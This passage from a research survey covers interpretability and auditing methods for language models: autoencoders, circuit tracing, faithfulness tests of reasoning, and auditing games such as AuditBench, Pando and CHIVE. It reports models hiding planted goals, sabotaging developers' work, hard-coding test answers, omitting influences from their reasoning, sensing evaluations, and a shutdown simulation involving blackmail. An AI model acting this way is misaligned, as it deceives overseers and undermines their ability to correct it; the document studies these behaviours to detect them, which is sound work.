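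*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this possibility by asking Claude for deliberately false guesses in the first stage of training. Although 99.3% of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally. Even with normal training, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the second stage. Both autoencoders usually quoted the latest token correctly, which may account for much of their success. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a true description, though the model and training set were small, and the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more truthful.

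### Circuit tracing

The methods described so far are used to look for what a model represents at a given point. A model can represent a fact without using it, so a practitioner looking for the cause of an error also needs to know what influenced the output. Practitioners can use circuit tracing, which Anthropic described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), to look for the chain of causes behind an output.

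The researchers first train a replacement for part of the network. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. They run it on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They then remove the weakest links, which leaves a diagram of the main paths, called an attribution graph.

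Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Because the replacement model is imperfect, the graph is a hypothesis about the real network, and researchers test it by changing features inside the original model. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

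Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check a natural-language autoencoder. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculating tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. In the graph, both numbers influenced the output, but the path from the model's own answer was stronger. A list of what the model represented would have included both numbers without showing why it reported 491.

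Each graph covers a single prompt and takes effort to interpret. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Asking the model

Asking a model why it gave an answer is much easier than tracing a circuit. But the reply is more text from the same model, and it may describe how people usually solve the problem, not how the model did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

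Training may improve these accounts. Karvonen and colleagues describe work in which models learned to explain their own internal features and to predict the effects of replacing some of their activations. Models explained their own computations better than a different model could, so they seem to have some access to their internals that other models lack.

Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more promising than an explanation given afterwards, because the model processes each written step before writing the next, and may need those steps to get a long calculation right. But the text can still omit something that influenced the answer, or be a justification for a conclusion the model had already reached.

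Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint. They ask a question with and without the hint. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning leaves it out, the reasoning is unfaithful. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave a model several solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The model then chose A more often on new questions, and the reasoning it gave supported that choice but left out the pattern.

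Models trained to reason at length do better but still leave out a great deal. Researchers at Anthropic repeated the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with hints such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. People in the exam experiment described earlier read R1's reasoning to decide whether to accept its answers, and they could not have seen an influence it left out.

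Planted hints are somewhat artificial, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one river is longer than another, and then asked again with the two swapped. Some models repeatedly answered "yes" to both versions, or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. Both answers cannot be right, so something other than the stated facts must have affected at least one of them. By the researchers' measure, this happened on 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

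The low rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is encouraging, but this test catches only reasoning that leads to contradictory answers. The hint test has a similar limit, since reasoning that mentions the hint may still omit other influences. The tests can therefore show that reasoning is unfaithful but not that it is complete.

Tools that read a model's activations might reveal an influence that its written output omits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and adjusted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear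 in the public version of the model.

### The case for reading internals

Sharkey and colleagues present mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts compute, as a way to be more confident about how AI systems will behave. Amodei argues with more urgency that developers cannot predict all the harmful things a model might do, because they do not design its mechanisms. Testing may not reveal deception, since a deceptive model could behave well during the test. Amodei compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. Opacity also keeps AI out of some useful work, such as mortgage decisions that lenders must by law be able to explain.

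Amodei's long-term aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find most of a model's faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers could use it to diagnose a problem and then check whether a fix has worked. In 2025, Amodei expected such a scan within five to ten years but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first. Amodei also gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

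The argument from deception gives a strong reason to want such a scan, but it is not evidence that the present tools will lead to one. Amodei himself thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, compared with the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Natural-language autoencoders have since made activations much easier to read, but a reader still has to work out which of the statements they generate are true.

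### Doubts within the field

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the field's leading groups, changed its approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had been disappointed by progress, including its own, towards reverse-engineering whole networks. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, which involved large models, long chains of reasoning and the use of other software.

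Sparse autoencoders were their main example. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but couldn't say what a lower error would make possible. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. When Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing safety tests, autoencoders did no better than a direction obtained from one pair of contrasting prompts.

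The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things no one thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting the model or reading its visible reasoning, and judging every tool by whether it helps with a defined task. Other groups have continued to work on autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a new version in June.

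Some researchers objected to the change. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The objection has some merit as an argument against making every project justify itself in advance, but it is a weaker argument for measuring success by reconstruction error. The artificial activations and the deliberately false descriptions both show that a tool can reconstruct well and still mislead its user.

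Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a practical test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and then miss any real deception. One test it recommends is harder to pass with such a shortcut. One group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model, and a second group tries to find the goal without being told what it is.

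## Tests on models with planted faults

Researchers call a test with a planted fault an auditing game. The fault might be a secret goal or a habit of flattering users. The auditors know the model has a fault but not what it is, and the researchers usually train the model not to admit the fault.

The planted fault gives researchers a known right answer, which most studies of explanations lack. Without one, they can't look up what a model was really representing, so they judge an autoencoder's description of it by indirect measures such as reconstruction error. In an auditing game, they can check whether the description led the auditor to the fault. They can also measure a tool's uplift by running the game with and without it. If auditors find the fault in 40% of attempts using chat alone and in 55% with the tool, the uplift is 15 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes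 such games as a prominent way to measure how useful interpretability tools are.

### Human teams and AI investigators

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and teams looked at which features were active.

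This result shows that people can find a hidden objective, but not how much each tool contributed, because a team that used several techniques might have succeeded without any particular one. The same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce and differ in skill.

AI agents can play the same game repeatedly from the same starting point. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model from the game by Marks and colleagues, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and it often fixated on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. In one example, the agent saw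 signs in the interpretability output that a model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. The success rates may be too high, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agent.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues created a much larger set of games for AI investigators. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

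Each behaviour has four versions. The researchers planted it using either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to the behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A run went as follows:

1. The investigator received chat access to the model and, in most runs, one extra tool.
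2. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens.
3. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
4. Another language model checked whether any of the guesses was right.

The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, or 896 runs per tool. The success rates included these:

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
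| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, not automated | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from an automated tester (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. It can also write what a user might say, or continue a reply whose first words the investigator has chosen (prefilling). In the automated versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the investigator receives all the results. The improvement came from the automation, since the same techniques without it were no better than ordinary chat.

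Automated text completion succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained with documents describing the planted behaviour. The overall rate of 58.0% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained with demonstrations. A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own fault tends to produce similar documents when it continues a text. A model whose fault arose by accident would seldom have been trained on such documents.

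### What the white-box tools added

The five white-box tools in AuditBench were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two forms of steering. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model seems about to produce. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes.

With the weaker method for discouraging admissions, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations. With the stronger method, they lowered average success by 3.5 points for the document models and 3.8 points for the demonstration models. Across all four groups, the average effect was close to zero.

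That average includes honesty steering, which was by far the worst tool. Judging from the figures, the other four raised success by about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and the other form of steering worked best, and each did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any group of models.

Autoencoders did make a large difference in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to show a tool making the difference, so it is not typical. The investigator did better on the same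 model with other tools, finding the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with automated text completion.

*AuditBench* does not penalise wrong guesses, and every model in it has a planted behaviour. Its success rates therefore do not measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a sound model. A practitioner who received ten guesses about an ordinary model would still have to check whether any were true.

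*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer method that uses an add-on to train a model to state behaviours it has learned. Investigators using it succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. The paper's figures for existing tools differ from those above, so the 59% can be compared only with the paper's own baselines.

### The tool-to-agent gap

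Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour judged whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on tests like this failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and propose three causes for it.

**Investigators often neglected useful tools or used them poorly.** In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the investigator never used it. The automated version reliably revealed some of the behaviours planted with documents, but investigators with the ordinary version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When prefilling, investigators often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which could reveal little new.

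**Noisy tools distracted the investigators.** Petri, the automated tester, holds many conversations with a model and reports the most worrying ones. Investigators that read its reports questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, and so missed behaviours they would normally have found. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, and the investigators then looked for those faults.

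In two cases, the investigator had good evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that gave the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was writing the expected answers into its code. In the other case, Petri's reports plainly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

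The last problem helps explain why the tools looked better when the researchers tested them alone. Someone who knows that a model cheats on tests will easily see why a feature for competition formats matters, but an investigator who doesn't know this sees the feature among many others and has to think of cheating before recognizing that it matters.

Automation partly solved the first problem by doing the work that the investigator neglected. Filters also helped by removing much of the noise from the white-box tools' output beforehand. A more capable investigator might need less help, and much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 now exist, so the gap measured here may be larger than the gap for the best current agents.

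### How far this applies to people

AuditBench did not test people, so it can be compared only loosely with studies that did, but some of the investigator's failures resemble those in the studies of data scientists. Two of the 11 participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues used their tool too little, and one who saw the spike at age 38 decided that it made sense. Like the investigator with the competition features, that person had the evidence but did not ask the right question about it.

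The investigator was instructed to find a planted behaviour, whereas the data scientists were free to conclude that nothing was wrong, and the plots seem to have encouraged them to do so. The danger that a tool will falsely reassure its user, a major concern in the studies of people, therefore hardly arises in an auditing game. Anthropic also notes that its agents sometimes failed in ways a person would not, such as by losing track of a long investigation, which limits what they can show about which tools would help human auditors.

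*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later game in which a human auditor worked with an automated agent to examine five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. The auditor identified all five correctly, while the agent's own report and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of them. The auditor recovered it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This result comes from one person in one game, but it suggests that an agent can lose evidence even after recognizing it.

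### Pando

A white-box tool may appear to reveal information that could have been obtained by prompting the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated what a tool adds from what the model's own explanation provides. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. The rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the ten features in each case.

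Suppose the rule is to buy any car with more than 200 horsepower that was made after 2015. One group of models learned to give the true reason with each answer. Another learned to give a false reason based on features that were not part of the rule, such as colour and brand. A third group learned only to answer yes or no.

An investigator saw ten cases with the tested model's answers and one tool's output for them. One language model wrote a rule from this information, and a second applied the rule to 90 new cases. The score was the share of the tested model's answers that the second language model predicted correctly. This test measures simulatability, the third step in the first section's list, with a program in place of a person.

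| Information added to the ten cases | Models that gave no reason | Models that gave the true reason | Models that gave a false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
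| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked better than any white-box tool when they gave true reasons, but did slightly more harm than good when they gave false ones. The only white-box tools that helped in all three groups were gradients, which score each feature the way the simplest saliency maps score pixels, and a related method called relevance patching. The others mostly changed the score by no more than a point or so compared with using no tool.

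Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what a tool can add. If *A* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve without the tool and *A′* the best with it, then

0 ≤ A′ − A ≤ √(I/2)

where *I* is the extra information that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond the new case, the earlier answers and the model's stated reason. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 of them. If *I* is 0.02, the gain cannot exceed √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help.

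The limit applies to an ideal user, who could always ignore a tool and so would never do worse with one. Honesty steering lowered success in AuditBench by 13 points, so the loss must have come from how the investigator used its time and evidence.

Even the best tool's gains in Pando were modest. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten cases and had them vote on each new case. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% for the three groups, without a language model or any access to the internals. Knowing the rule's form helped almost as much as relevance patching when the models gave false reasons, and about half as much in the other two groups. A practitioner auditing a real model will seldom know the form of the rule.

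Relevance patching was more useful for finding which features mattered than for making predictions. For models that gave no reason, it raised the score for naming the right features from 61.6% to 78.4%, but raised the accuracy of predictions by less than 5 points. An investigator who knows that horsepower matters still has to work out whether the threshold is 150 or 200, and a rule with four features can have 15 such decision points. Relevance patching helped more when the investigator had fewer cases, adding about 10 points of accuracy when there were only three.

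The other tools seem to have failed because they measured which features a model represented rather than which ones it used. A tool that gives colour a high score in every model, for example, can't show which models use colour. For the car models, nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores was explained by which feature was being scored, and only about 2% by whether the rule used that feature. For relevance patching, whether the rule used the feature explained about 56%.

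Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. The agent tried 78 variants but beat relevance patching by only one or two points. This makes it less likely that a simple change in how the investigator uses these tools would have greatly improved the results, though Pando's models are small and its rules are much tidier than most real faults.

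### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning (further training) a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can make the fault unrealistically easy to find. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. They then turned the average difference into words, or added it to the model's activations while the model generated text.

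One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes. The words recovered from its activations included "culinary", though the web texts were unrelated to baking. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking cakes.

An AI agent given this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, after at most five exchanges with them. The best agent without it did so for 39%, after up to 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar trace in the weights of AuditBench's models, where the changes that produced the planted behaviour were concentrated in a few directions.

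Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, training can reduce the error by making the model represent cakes all the time. Adding unrelated texts to the training data greatly weakened the trace, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too.

Szablewski and colleagues found this remedy unreliable. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions, in two small base models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two and made no difference in four.

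How the researchers planted a habit strongly affected how easy it was to find, and the best method for one habit or base model was often not the best for another. Habits were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training. They were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. A tool's score on one set of planted faults may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the tool.

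The strongest results in this study also came from comparing each model with a version that lacked the habit. The tools generally did worse without such a version, and auditors of a real model often don't have one.

These findings suggest that auditing games make white-box tools look better than they are, but planted faults can also make them look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of Pando's models and found that fine-tuning had damaged their general abilities, with chat scores falling to 86% of the original model's. When they planted the same rules with a gentler method, most of the lost ability returned. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. Pando's results may therefore understate how well this tool works, though the evidence is only a correlation.

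Wang and colleagues then planted more realistic faults, in which a model's answers to medical questions depended improperly on a patient's sex, age or race. All three of their white-box tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Chat alone worked best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. This agrees with Pando's finding that white-box tools add little when a model gives its true reasons.

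A game can also be unfair to the auditor if the planted behaviour seldom appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. An auditor may find nothing in the other six because there is little planted behaviour to find. The success rates above come from the larger Llama models, which this check did not cover.

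Planting a fault can introduce others by accident. In a fifth of the AuditBench transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues sampled, the model finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. They found this fault by having a language model read the transcripts, not by examining activations. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, corrected it and repeated their experiments. *Would this change your answer?* calls it unclear whether the benefit of white-box tools in auditing games carries over to faults that no one planted. Anthropic found no such benefit in the tests described in the next section.

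## Tests on behaviour that arose without planting

When a fault arises by accident, researchers have no record of its cause to check an explanation against, but they can still test what the explanation implies. If a model misreads a piece of code because of a misleading name, changing the name should remove the error, and anyone who can run the model can check whether it does.

### Explanations as predictions

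*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it decides.

The researchers had language models write questions related to each explanation. People judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers then put the questions to the model that had given the explanation. They defined an explanation's precision as the share of implied answers that matched the model's own. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslims and pork is not commonly eaten there. It then answered that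 pork belly is not hard to find in Casablanca.

On yes-or-no questions about facts, the precision of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations averaged about 80%. Whether a model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.02), although raters' judgements of plausibility correlated with each other at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like is therefore unlikely to make the explanations more informative.

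The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the study did not measure how well people could predict the same answers without an explanation. Later studies added this comparison.

### Finding odd behaviour and its cause

In August 2026, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme published *Would this change your answer?*, which extends the approach to odd behaviour in ordinary use. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works as follows:

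1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing the behaviour, which then stays fixed.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model gives 30 new answers, and another language model applies the fixed question to each one.
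4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation. The researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

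Other edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma was wrong 57% of the time when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", but only 10% of the time when they were named "multiplier" and "offset". Removing the rest of the script did not help, and Gemma was still wrong 73% of the time when a comment explained what the parameters did. It usually did the arithmetic correctly but then gave a range that fitted the names instead.

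The researchers base their claims only on the measured results, because many of the investigator's explanations probably miss part of the cause. One claim is that renaming the parameters would change how often the error occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by no more than 15, and they discard the cases in between. With 30 answers before and after an edit, chance can easily shift a rate by 10 points, so discarding these cases removes most of the doubtful ones. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each worth testing.

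The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur when they made the same edit in different words. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model.

### No uplift from three white-box tools

The researchers then asked whether white-box tools would help someone judge these claims. An AI predictor read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. In other runs, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three kinds of tool had helped in auditing games. The table gives the AUC for the claims about Gemma (guessing scores 0.5):

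| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not improve Opus 4.8's predictions about Qwen3-8B, whether or not that model reasoned at length before answering.

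To get better results, the researchers varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, and rewrote the prompts by hand. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. None of this produced any uplift, and restoring the claims they had filtered out did not change the result for Gemma.

### Why the tools did not help

Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 8% to 16% of claims after using a tool, and some of these changes, but no more than half, were improvements. Neglect of the tools, which was common among investigators in AuditBench, does not explain this result.

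The natural-language autoencoder usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but it almost never stated that one caused the other. The researchers took 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour and had a language model search the autoencoder's descriptions for such a statement. The language model found one for three claims, or 0.6%. When the search covered the descriptions for every token of the conversation, instead of just the tokens the predictor had chosen, the figure rose to 1.2%.

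Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. Combining them with its original estimates raised the AUC by 0.001.

The descriptions helped in some cases. Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that Gemma was representing MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor treated a reminder as unlikely to make a difference. It lowered its estimate that the claim was true from 50% to 25%, and the claim was false.

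In another case the descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Its estimate of the chance that the change would have an effect fell from 56% to 32%.

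When the natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's verdict, the change was usually towards "no effect". Accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%. The predictor seems to have treated the absence of a stated link as evidence that no link existed.

An auditor can find many planted faults just by noticing an out-of-place subject in the activations, such as baking in the previous section. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually already in the prompt, among hundreds of other words, and the predictor needs to know which of those words matter.

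### How far the result extends

The predictors could read the model's activations but could not change them or edit the prompt, because doing so would have let them run the experiment they were supposed to predict. This rule excluded steering and other interventions. The researchers also did not test circuit tracing, which looks for influences between parts of a network and so might find a link that the tested methods missed.

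CHIVE also finds only causes that a prompt edit can isolate, and anyone with access to the model could make that edit without a white-box tool. The researchers accept this and treat their test as a substitute for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized a safety test. They regard a tool's failure on the checkable questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a tool might be good at detecting what a model suspects about its situation and still be unable to explain why the model misread a function.

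The predictors were also all language models, which can easily read a long conversation closely. A person who only skimmed the conversation might gain more from a short description of the activations, or be misled by it more often.

Better tools may also change the result. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes natural-language autoencoders that produce fewer false claims and use activations from several layers and tokens. These did better on tests such as recognizing when a hint had misled a model, though long training made some results worse. Testing them on CHIVE's claims would be useful.

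### Tools as a source of hypotheses

One reply is that CHIVE tests the wrong skill. On this view, a white-box tool is not reliable enough to show which explanation is correct, but it can suggest explanations for people to test by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder seemed to do this for versions of Claude. Two have already come up: a tool result that the model misreported because it had worked out the answer itself, and a rhyme that it planned in advance. The other two were:

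- **Language switching.** The model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.
- **Answer thrashing.** The model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning led to the right one. It had memorized the problem from training data that gave the wrong answer.

The language case shows how a tool can provide a lead. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, one English prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions of the model's activations pointed to Russian before that word appeared. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not remove the association. The researchers then suspected the training data, searched it and found the faulty examples.

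*Would this change your answer?* reports a test of whether anyone needed the tool to think of these causes. The researchers described each behaviour without mentioning its cause and asked two older models for their five best guesses, ten times each. Both models had finished training before the cases appeared, so they could not have memorized the answers. The table shows how many of the ten attempts included the published cause:

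| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three guesses | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Misreported tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The researchers conclude that good hypotheses are rarely scarce. They expect that a leading model could nearly always come close to the cause of a particular behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the hard part is picking the right guess, which is the skill CHIVE tests.

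This answers the reply fairly well, but it rests on only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have given unintentional hints. Guesses can also take a lot of work to check. Someone with 50 possible causes for the Russian answers might have to search the training data many times, and a tool that pointed to the right cause early would make many of those searches unnecessary. The researchers did not measure how much work such a tool would save.

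They accept that tools can suggest useful hypotheses in other kinds of work, such as scanning many conversations for anything unusual or looking for a planted fault. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors in one auditing game found a hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with this tool and in under 3% without it.

### Questions that no one can check

Anthropic also uses white-box tools on questions that no experiment can easily settle. With each major release, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Its February 2026 card includes case studies on misrepresented tool results, unexpected language switching and suspicion of being evaluated. According to *Would this change your answer?*, Anthropic used interpretability tools for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 cards to look for things the models did not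 express, including awareness of being tested, reasoning about how a grader would score them, and negative emotions. Anthropic mostly hedges its conclusions in these cards because no one knows the right answers.

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested may behave worse in real use. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer. In some runs, Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the descriptions of its activations included statements such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

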